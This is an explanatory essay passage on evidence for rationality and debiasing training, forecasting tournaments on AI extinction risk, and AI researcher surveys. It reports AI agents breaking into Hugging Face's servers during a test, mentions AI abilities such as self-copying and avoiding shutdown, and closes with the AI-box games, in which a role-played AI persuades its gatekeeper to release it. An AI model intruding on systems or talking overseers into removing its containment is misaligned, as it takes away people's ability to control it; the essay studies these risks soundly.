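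Each side accused the other of motivated reasoning. A supporter suggested that AI researchers may dismiss the danger because accepting it would mean their own work was harmful. A critic answered that safety researchers have a similar reason to believe in the danger, because otherwise they would be working on a problem that doesn't exist. Both are probably right about some people. If a course corrects motivated reasoning in general, it should leave some participants more worried about AI and others less. Knowing how many moved each way would be useful, but it wouldn't show who had moved closer to the truth.

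### What changed a year after a workshop

CFAR's largest published evaluation came before this change of focus. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* surveyed people who attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. About a week before their workshop, 196 people filled in a questionnaire. About a year later, 135 of them (69%) answered it again. Their average age at the start was 27.

The table shows some of the changes as effect sizes, which are the change in the average divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differed at the start. An effect of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the original group to above 62% of it. A result is statistically significant here if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

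| Measure | Effect size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and finishing projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or studies | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often people find a useful new technique | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| A logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
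| Conversations about one's own biases and plans | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Of the 24 measures that Keys reports, 13 improved significantly. Chance alone would have produced about one significant result, so participants' answers did change, but it is harder to tell why.

Keys had no comparison group. To create one by random selection, CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year, which Keys considered too expensive. Without one, it is difficult to know which changes would have happened anyway. For example, the share of participants in a romantic relationship rose from 58% to 67%, which accounts for most of the increase in their satisfaction with their romantic lives. Perhaps the workshop gave them confidence, or perhaps some single people in their twenties would have found partners that year without it.

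Keys gives some good reasons to think that growing up doesn't fully explain the improvement. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 a year at this age, but the participants' rose by 0.24. The time between surveys also varied, from about six to eighteen months. If participants were improving steadily for other reasons, those who waited longer should have improved more, but they didn't.

Another possibility is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high scores to be followed by more typical ones. Suppose a woman usually rates her life 6 out of 10 and signs up for a workshop during a bad few months, when she rates it 4. A year later she is back at 6, and without a comparison group the two-point rise would look like an effect of the workshop. This is a particular worry for one of the larger improvements, a fall of 0.31 in how stuck people felt their lives were, because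 feeling stuck is an obvious reason to sign up. Keys asked five CFAR staff whether people tended to arrive at a high or a low point, and their average answer was 0.4 on a scale from −10 (low) to 10 (high). All five said they were guessing, so this is reassuring only if their guesses were accurate.

The missing answers matter less. If the 61 people who didn't reply had not changed, every effect would shrink to 69% of its size, and the largest would fall from 0.45 to 0.31. Keys thinks this assumption is too pessimistic. Extra reminders raised the response rate for the last two workshops to 88%, and their participants' average improvement was the same as in the whole sample.

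A bigger problem is that participants rated themselves. The workshop teaches people to think in advance about obstacles to their plans, and the survey item on how often they do this showed one of the largest improvements in the study. Keys puts less weight on this result because participants may have learned the right answer without changing their behavior. Wishful thinking is less likely to distort answers about income and hours worked, and neither changed, though a year may be too short for better habits to affect someone's pay.

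CFAR had also run a small randomised trial in 2012, which found that attendees became more emotionally stable and more confident that they could solve their problems. Keys found both improvements again. Both studies are imperfect, but they have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either study alone. The workshops probably made some participants a little happier and more effective.

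### What the study says about reasoning

CFAR was supposed to reduce the risk from AI by improving people's reasoning, but the study provides very little evidence on whether its workshop did that. Keys tested four kinds of error. To stop people from remembering the answers, Keys gave each question to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half a year later. This made the groups so small that for three of the four errors, including poor calibration, Keys couldn't detect any significant error in the sample to begin with, and so couldn't measure whether the workshop reduced it.

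The fourth was a logic puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. If she is, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

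Before the workshop, 34% of one half got this right, and a year later 43% of the other half did. With about 60 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 17 percentage points, so the true change could be anywhere from a decline of 8 points to an improvement of 26. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 9 points, Keys would have needed about 450 people in each half. That is about 900 altogether, nearly as many as the 909 participants CFAR had had in total by July 2017.

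So the study gives almost no evidence about whether the workshops improved reasoning. Keys says it did not focus on how accurate participants' beliefs were or what effect participants had on the world. CFAR had tried to measure reasoning in 2012 by interviewing people about intellectual topics and scoring their answers, but the scores were unreliable and it gave up the method.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid for it

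Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, supported CFAR anyway, for a different reason. Its *Center for Applied Rationality* explains a grant of $1 million in January 2018. The grant-maker was primarily interested in the workshops because they brought people into effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good, or strengthened their ties to it. It hoped that very able people would then choose careers with more impact, and it noted CFAR's particular interest in finding people to work on the risks of advanced AI. It would judge the grant mainly by whether CFAR could show that its programmes had led people to such careers.

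This standard is easier to apply than a test of reasoning, and it bears directly on whether training reaches the people whose decisions matter. But a workshop can meet it without improving anybody's reasoning. If a gifted programmer meets someone from MIRI at a workshop dinner and takes a job there, the grant has succeeded by this standard, even if she learned nothing from the classes. Whether her move lowers the risk from AI then depends on how useful MIRI's work is.

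The standard also adds a financial incentive to the earlier worry about bias. Suppose another participant thinks hard about AI, concludes that the danger is exaggerated and becomes a doctor. She may have reasoned better than any other participant, but she does not increase the number of people working on AI. An organisation that depends on a funder who uses this standard has a reason to prefer the programmer, whatever its instructors intend.

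When Open Philanthropy made its first general grant to CFAR in 2016, of about $1 million, it had doubts about CFAR's management and thought CFAR had improved little in two years, except perhaps in running the summer programme for MIRI. By 2018 it was satisfied that CFAR had largely met its targets. In February 2020 it made an exit grant of $375,000, enough to run CFAR for about a year. The three general grants totalled $2.41 million.

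CFAR published case studies of its own effect on existential risk in January 2017. One was about the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from technology. Two of the institute's founders, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, had attended CFAR workshops. They also helped organise a conference in Puerto Rico that, according to CFAR's supporters, did a lot to persuade Elon Musk to take AI safety seriously. If so, two participants mattered more than hundreds of others, which fits Salamon's view that reaching the right people is important. But both men may well have done the same without CFAR, since people who spend four and a half days studying reasoning with a group close to MIRI are often interested in AI already. A comparison with people who applied but didn't attend would help show how much the workshops added.

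### Closing and starting again

CFAR stopped its workshops when the pandemic began. CFAR's *About* (2025) says it had run about 60 since 2012 and then "declared narrative bankruptcy", which seems to mean it no longer believed the story it had been telling about itself. It spent about five years in what *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) calls hibernation, although it held at least one main workshop in 2022.

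CFAR started running workshops again in November 2025 with one in California, which it says went quite well. It planned a second near Austin, Texas, for January 2026, and after those two it scheduled another in the San Francisco Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October 2026. The workshops combine older classes, such as the one on trigger-action plans, with new material. About eight people develop the classes part-time.

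CFAR's aims are more modest now than in 2015, when Keys described its long-term aim as a community of capable, clear-thinking and well-meaning people who could solve the world's important problems. CFAR now asks people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality" instead of "the Center", because it doesn't want to look like the one official home of the subject. It says it wants to create a place where enthusiasts can "trade notes about how our minds work". That is a reasonable aim for a small charity, but it is hard to see how it would reach the people who decide whether to continue a dangerous test.

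### Controlled trials of bias training

Psychologists also have reasons to doubt that knowing about biases protects people from them. Daniel Kahneman helped to discover the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he describes writing a school textbook on judgement with a team that expected to finish in about two years. When he asked the team's expert on curricula how long similar groups had taken, the expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team ignored this and finished eight years later.

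Some short training has done better than his story suggests. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested computer games and videos made for a research programme of the American intelligence agencies. In each of two experiments, more than 200 people took a test of three biases, then either played a game or watched an instructional video. They took another version of the test immediately afterwards and again at least two months later.

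The first experiment covered confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks), the bias blind spot (believing that one is less biased than other people) and the tendency to explain what people do by their character when their circumstances explain it better. In the game, players search for a missing neighbour and make judgements along the way that tend to bring out these biases. After each stage, the game shows them where they went wrong and gives them more practice problems. The second experiment covered three other biases, including anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate).

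The games reduced each bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% at the later test. The videos reduced each by at least 19% both times. Someone who scored 50 out of 100 for bias would score 34 or less after playing the game and about 38 or less two months later. People also improved on kinds of problems that the training hadn't included. These are large effects for a single session, which a busy researcher could fit in far more easily than a four-and-a-half-day workshop.

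The tests measured bias directly, so they avoid the main weakness of CFAR's survey. But the experiments compared the game with the video, not with an untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. This is unlikely to explain why the game did better than the video. A more important limit is that participants knew they were taking a test about bias, whereas people at work aren't told that their next decision will involve a particular bias.

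Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) addressed this problem in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They gave one of the games to 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. The students also had to solve a business case about a racing team, and nobody told them it was connected to the game. Their timetables determined whether they played the game before or after the case, so the researchers could compare trained students with untrained ones.

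The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal failed in cold weather. A racing team that has had several engine failures must decide whether to race on a cold day. To judge whether temperature matters, one has to compare the occasions when something failed with those when nothing did. Failures occurred in both cool and warm weather, so anyone who looks only at them may decide that temperature doesn't matter. Before the Challenger disaster, seals were damaged in all four shuttle launches below about 18°C, but in only three of the twenty warmer launches.

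Trained students were 29% less likely than untrained ones to choose the worse option, which was to race. Their written answers suggest that they did better because they spent less effort defending their first idea. This is the best evidence in this section that bias training can transfer, because the problem looked nothing like the game and nobody reminded the students of their training. But they worked on the case only weeks after playing the game. The researchers also grouped students by timetable rather than at random, so the two groups may have differed in some other way.

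It is also one study by people who helped develop the training. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for research on whether such effects last and carry over to other situations. They found only twelve studies that adequately tested people again after at least two weeks, and eleven of those were about games. Most found that some of the benefit remained. Only one of the twelve adequately tested transfer to a different kind of task. They concluded that there wasn't yet enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life. That seems fair, although the evidence is lacking mostly because few studies have looked for transfer, not because studies looked and failed to find it.

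### From a racing team to an AI laboratory

The Challenger case resembles AI companies' decisions more closely than most psychology experiments do. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice on 27 June, when they let the hacking test continue. Someone defending a first impression would have looked for harmless explanations of the agents' messages. Looking for signs that the agents had got out takes the same skill the students needed.

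Suppose the game would work as well on AI decisions as it did on the tests two months later. Its 24% can then replace the invented 30% in the sum near the beginning, where half of the risk came from errors and training reached a fifth of the people who decide:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

If only a third of the benefit carried over to decisions about AI, the training would remove 0.8% of the risk. If all of the benefit carried over and the training reached the few people whose decisions account for 60% of the risk from error, it would remove 7.2%. Even the lowest of these estimates would easily justify an afternoon of training if the risk of takeover is anywhere near one in ten. But neither CFAR's survey nor these trials measured decisions about AI, so the share of the benefit that would carry over is a guess. The assumption that the benefit would last longer than a few months is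 also a guess.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by copying the racing study. OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face attack is detailed enough to make a realistic case, with the names and some circumstances changed. Researchers could train half the participating laboratory employees before they read the case and half afterwards, then compare how many in each group chose to let the test continue. If 60% of untrained people would let it continue and training reduced that share by 29%, to about 43%, the trial would need about 125 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More than enough employees to fill such a trial signed the letter about pacing AI development. But they would be deciding about a written case, with no competitor about to release a model and no manager waiting for the results.

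## Forecasting tournaments and the disagreement over AI risk

Forecasting tournaments test people's judgement over months or years, on questions nobody can answer yet, whereas a trial with laboratory employees would test one decision on one afternoon. The tournaments also let researchers see whether people who reason well come to agree about AI after debating it thoroughly.

### How to score a forecast

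A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. It takes a hundred or so such forecasts to find out whether she is. If she gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, she may still be well calibrated.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For an event that happens, a forecast of 0.9 scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and one of 0.6 scores 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecasts score 0.81 and 0.36, so a confident forecast scores much worse than a cautious one when it is wrong.

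Good calibration isn't enough for a good score. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A man who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but he scores 0.25 and can't tell anyone when to take an umbrella. A woman who says 80% on half of the days and 20% on the others, and is equally well calibrated, scores

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain and says so can expect a score of 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive, she can expect 0.25.

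### An hour of training

In 2011 the research agency of the American intelligence services, which also paid for the bias games, began a four-year tournament in forecasting world events. Teams typically had to predict whether a leader would lose office or a country would leave the euro by a certain date. One team, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers. It randomly assigned some to a short course on forecasting and others to no training, then compared their Brier scores.

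The course taught people to begin with a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. To estimate whether a president will fall from power within a year, for example, a forecaster would first look up how often similar presidents have done so, then consider what is special about this one. The course also taught people to average several estimates, use statistical models, watch for common biases and review old forecasts for mistakes.

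Welton Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, reported that trained volunteers scored 6–11% better than untrained ones. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that a tutorial of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10% for a whole tournament year. That would lower an average score from 0.20 to 0.18, which is like giving 58% instead of 55% to every event that happens. The gain is small, but the training took only about an hour, and the gain was measured on forecasts of real events rather than on puzzles about bias.

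This is stronger evidence of a lasting benefit than most trials of bias training provide. But the volunteers kept practising all year and knew somebody would score them. Most of their questions also had answers within about a year, so the trial can't show whether the same lesson would help with a question about 2100.

### The tournament of 2022

Each year the Good Judgment Project named about 2% of its volunteers, the most accurate ones, superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped to found, later asked superforecasters about threats to humanity's survival. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and also included experts on such threats. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, in four stages. The organisers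 designed the incentives to encourage accurate forecasts and reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts' figure is about eight times as high, and the two groups moved very little towards each other. Even the lower estimate is alarming, because with eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

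### Eight weeks of argument

The two groups may have disagreed because they had not listened to each other closely enough. To test this, FRI asked 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk to study the question together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. It published the study, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", in March 2024.

The eleven sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven worried participants were all experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy (which paid for the study) and other effective altruists had recommended. Everyone read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, as Ana and Ben did in the double crux example. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

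The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Matthews (2024) explained in Vox that this meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answers to this and other questions.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried participants |
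|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outdoes humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main influence on the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap in the main estimate shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. Many participants said the arguments they had heard weren't what changed their forecasts.

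The groups were still far apart. A 0.12% chance is odds of about 1 to 832, and a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. To move from the first to the second, a sceptic using Bayes' theorem would need evidence about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. In the earlier example, a test result was three times as likely from a deceptive system as from an honest one. A sceptic would need five independent pieces of evidence of that strength to reach 20%.

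In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same probabilities and update them by Bayes' theorem must agree if each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows, and so on. The participants were not ideal reasoners, but they also seem to have started from very different assumptions. Even if they had reasoned flawlessly, they could still have disagreed after eight weeks.

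FRI chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and such people are probably harder to persuade than most. With only eleven people on each side, one or two changes of mind could also shift a group's median. So the study is fairly good evidence that argument doesn't bring committed opponents closer to agreement, and weaker evidence about people who are undecided. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, explores the "limits" of this kind of collaboration, according to its subtitle.

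### What the two groups disagreed about

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about arguments on the Lex Fridman Podcast, points out that people on both sides of the AI risk debate generally want AI to benefit humanity and to avoid a catastrophe. Participants in FRI's study disagreed mostly about what will happen.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. FRI found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader who commented on the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried position left out the first point in the worried group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

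The omission may matter a lot, because an estimate of the risk depends on whether catastrophe or survival seems to require many steps. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance, its probability is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with a 95% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even though each step has only a 5% chance of going wrong. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' actual estimates.

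The groups agreed about much of the technology. Both thought that AI would very probably outdo humans at most valuable intellectual work this century. They disagreed about what would happen next:

- how long AI will take to become far better than humans at everything that matters
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would be difficult even for very advanced AI
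- how well society will respond to the danger

These are close to the disputed steps in MIRI's argument. Some sceptics thought an AI would need strong physical as well as intellectual abilities to do so much harm, or that many odd tasks would still need people.

Timing matters more than the estimates for 2100 suggest. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and many of them found their own estimates worryingly high. They spread this risk over centuries, while the worried group put most of theirs before 2100. If the sceptics are right, people will have far longer to learn from accidents, as Pinker expects them to.

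These differences reflected more general ones. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. It was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future, but said they would change their minds if they saw AI systems doing dangerous things.

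In the comments on the results, one reader suggested that the worried group has to use long arguments because it is predicting something that has never happened, whereas a sceptic can point to history. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. He thought an argument that fails to move people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough. He also thought the worried group had more to lose by changing its mind, because its members are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate to 2%.

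That warning about motives is fair, and it resembles the one CFAR's critics gave. But superforecasters may be biased too. They earned their title on short-term questions, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right. That habit may mislead them if AI is an exception.

For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. It makes sense to pay attention when well-informed friends change theirs. But if everyone in a group is waiting for the others to change first, the group may keep the same view for a long time, however good its members are at weighing evidence.

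### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. Four of these were about what AI could do. Three concerned scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

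| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. On each question, the experts had given the actual outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Together, the four results would favour the experts' expectations by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the true figure is much lower because the same improvement in language models lies behind all of them. The results still give anyone who relied on the superforecasters' 2022 view of AI progress a reason to expect faster progress.

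The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast had machines removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expect fast progress in technology generally, which happened to be right for AI.

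Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. A typical member of the public would have ranked near the bottom 3% of the tournament. But individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy much more than being a superforecaster or an expert did. A laboratory could easily do the same by asking several people for separate estimates and taking the median before it decides whether to restart a test.

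FRI had hoped the early results would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly.

FRI also surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and skilled forecasters every month. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, which asked when a scenario of rapid AI progress might happen and how AI would affect people's ability to solve problems and make difficult decisions. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the public expected less progress than the panel's experts in 71% of forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was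 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. The experts of 2022 underestimated AI progress, so these experts may be doing the same, but company heads have commercial reasons to predict fast progress.

### What 1,580 AI researchers said

Most people who build AI have never entered a forecasting tournament. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, whose doubts about the case for AI risk came up earlier, has surveyed them since 2016. Its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, before the accidents of 2026.

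According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

The median researcher gave a 10% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher figures. A year earlier the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%. AI Impacts asked the question in three ways, and in the combined answers 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. These figures aren't directly comparable to FRI's, because the question set no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but lose control.

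Ninety per cent of the people AI Impacts invited didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually worried. If researchers who see at least a 10% chance of disaster were twice as likely to answer as the others, they would make up 51% of respondents but only about 34% of everyone invited. If they were three times as likely, the share would fall to about 26%, which would still mean that about a quarter of published AI researchers see a serious danger. In a forum discussion of the previous survey, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter thought effects this large were implausible, because the invitation described a survey about progress in AI and gave worried people no special reason to answer.

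It's even less clear how the researchers interpreted the questions. Their median date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2098. It's hard to see how machines could do every task 56 years before they could do every job. AI Impacts couldn't fully explain the difference, though the wording may account for some of it. The organisation says in its *FAQ* that it keeps asking similar questions in different ways because earlier answers had changed with the wording. If small changes in wording can move a date by half a century, an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction is probably rough too.

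Astral Codex Ten cites the survey as evidence that concern about extinction isn't a marketing trick by AI companies, since most respondents were academics. The survey supports this, especially as AI Impacts thinks it under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. But being independent of those companies doesn't make the researchers good at forecasting.

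Most of the researchers (72%) wanted more research on safety, but they disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the present one. AI helping to spread false information was a substantial or extreme concern for 83%, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

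Estimates from other groups show how much the answer depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began. The question was slightly different, and people who go to such an event are likely to be worried already. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three of them, all mathematics professors at the same university, put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%. Others thought it was low, and some said that nobody knows enough to give a figure.

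*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking people how strong the evidence is for and against a disaster, as well as how likely they think one is. It calls the strength of the evidence for a claim "belief", and 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it "plausibility". If a researcher has evidence worth 0.05 for a catastrophe and 0.4 against one, her belief is 0.05 and her plausibility is 0.6. Another researcher, with stronger evidence on both sides, might have a belief of 0.08 and a plausibility of 0.12. Both could answer "10%" in a survey, even though the first has much less evidence to go on.

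### Forecasts that nobody can check

Tournaments work because events eventually show who was right, but extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts. If humanity is still here in 2100, a sceptic who said 0.12% will get a Brier score of almost zero, and a worried forecaster who said 20% will get 0.04 (lower is better). The sceptic will win whenever anyone is alive to check, even if the true chance was 20% or more. A forecaster who cared only about her score should therefore say 0% whatever she believed, so the Brier score no longer rewards honesty.

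Humanity's survival wouldn't settle the question fairly either, just as surviving one game of Russian roulette doesn't show that it was safe. Checking a 20% forecast would require many similar cases, but there will be only one outcome for humanity to observe.

Skill at short-term forecasting may not help much with AI risk. A forecaster who predicts elections finds out within months whether she relied too much on the polls, and can correct herself. Nobody has had that kind of practice with superintelligence. The rule of always predicting no change also did well, so a good score over three years may partly reflect caution, which would be the wrong habit if AI is about to change a great deal.

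The best reply is that the two views predict different things long before 2100. FRI's participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown.

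An example with invented numbers shows how such a question can separate the views. Suppose a worried person gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and thinks METR is 50% likely to find these abilities by 2030. Her estimate will rise to 28% if it does and fall to 12% if it doesn't. A sceptic starts at 0.12% and thinks the finding is only 10% likely. The finding would raise his estimate to 1%, and its absence would lower it to about 0.02%.

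As in the earlier example of a safety test, the worried person's two possible estimates average out to where she started, at 20%. But the sceptic, who thinks METR will probably find nothing, expects her estimate to fall to

0.1 × 28% + 0.9 × 12% = 13.6%.

She expects his estimate to rise to about 0.5%. Each thinks the evidence will bring the other closer to their own view, and by 2030 they will know more about which of them was right about this.

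Some questions are useless for this purpose. The notes to the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) published data describe a forecaster, Eve, who thinks there is a 15% chance of a deadly cyberattack before 2030. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and would not change that estimate whether or not the attack happened, so the question has no value for her, however important cyberattacks are for other reasons. FRI found that many popular topics, including AI's near-term effect on the economy, were also weak cruxes.

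FRI expected even one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the median participants, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, which was less than it had hoped. The groups also differed on what would change their minds. The worried participants mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics looked for new lethal technologies or for AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Evidence that reassured one group might therefore have little effect on the other.

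The question about METR was an exception because it mattered to both groups. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. This was close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics wanted, although it didn't show that an AI could survive on its own and resist shutdown. FRI could ask the same 22 people whether the attack changed their estimates. If the sceptics' estimates hardly changed, FRI could reasonably ask what evidence would change them. It should also ask the worried group whether years without such an attack would change theirs.

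Most of the debate study's questions will have answers in 2030, and so will many from the 2022 tournament. One is whether Nick Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts' view of how fast AI improves by nine to one. Most of the checkable predictions in *AI 2027* are also about the speed of AI progress. The questions about METR's findings and the progress of alignment research will give more evidence about whether people can control the AI they have built.

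## People facing AI that persuades and argues better than they do

A superintelligence would probably argue better than anyone supervising it. If it asked for something dangerous, such as access to the internet, its supervisors might have to refuse without being able to say what was wrong with its reasons. Yudkowsky was warning about this by 2002, when some people hoped to keep a dangerous AI on a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its programmers. He replied that an AI much smarter than humans would talk somebody into letting it out. When people said they could simply refuse, he offered to test this by playing the AI.

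### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky and a "gatekeeper" typed messages to each other in private for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't agreed to release the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid him a small sum. Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote down later, the gatekeeper may respond with logic, nonsense or flat refusal, but has to keep talking. The person playing the AI may say anything, but can't offer real bribes or win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released. Neither may ever reveal what they said.

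In the AI-box experiment, Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. He played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out. The article *AI-box experiment* quotes his account of three more games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

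Yudkowsky's three wins in five games would be unsurprising if his true success rate were anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The secrecy of the transcripts is a bigger problem. Yudkowsky keeps them secret because he thinks anyone who read one would insist that they wouldn't have given in. He is probably right, but the secrecy also means nobody can check whether the gatekeepers gave in for a reason that would apply to a real AI. In *Here’s my theory on this particular AI-Box experiment*, a commenter suggests that the person playing the AI may have pointed to a real-world consequence of the game. For example, a gatekeeper who wanted people to take AI seriously might have released the pretend AI because its win would make the danger more believable, a motive that somebody guarding a real AI wouldn't have.

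Other people have played since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, the winner of two games tells gatekeepers to resist any sympathy for the AI and never to play against a friend, which suggests that the wins depended largely on emotional pressure. Such stories don't seem to make people less confident that they could resist. In the discussion of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a reader offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could make him open the box.

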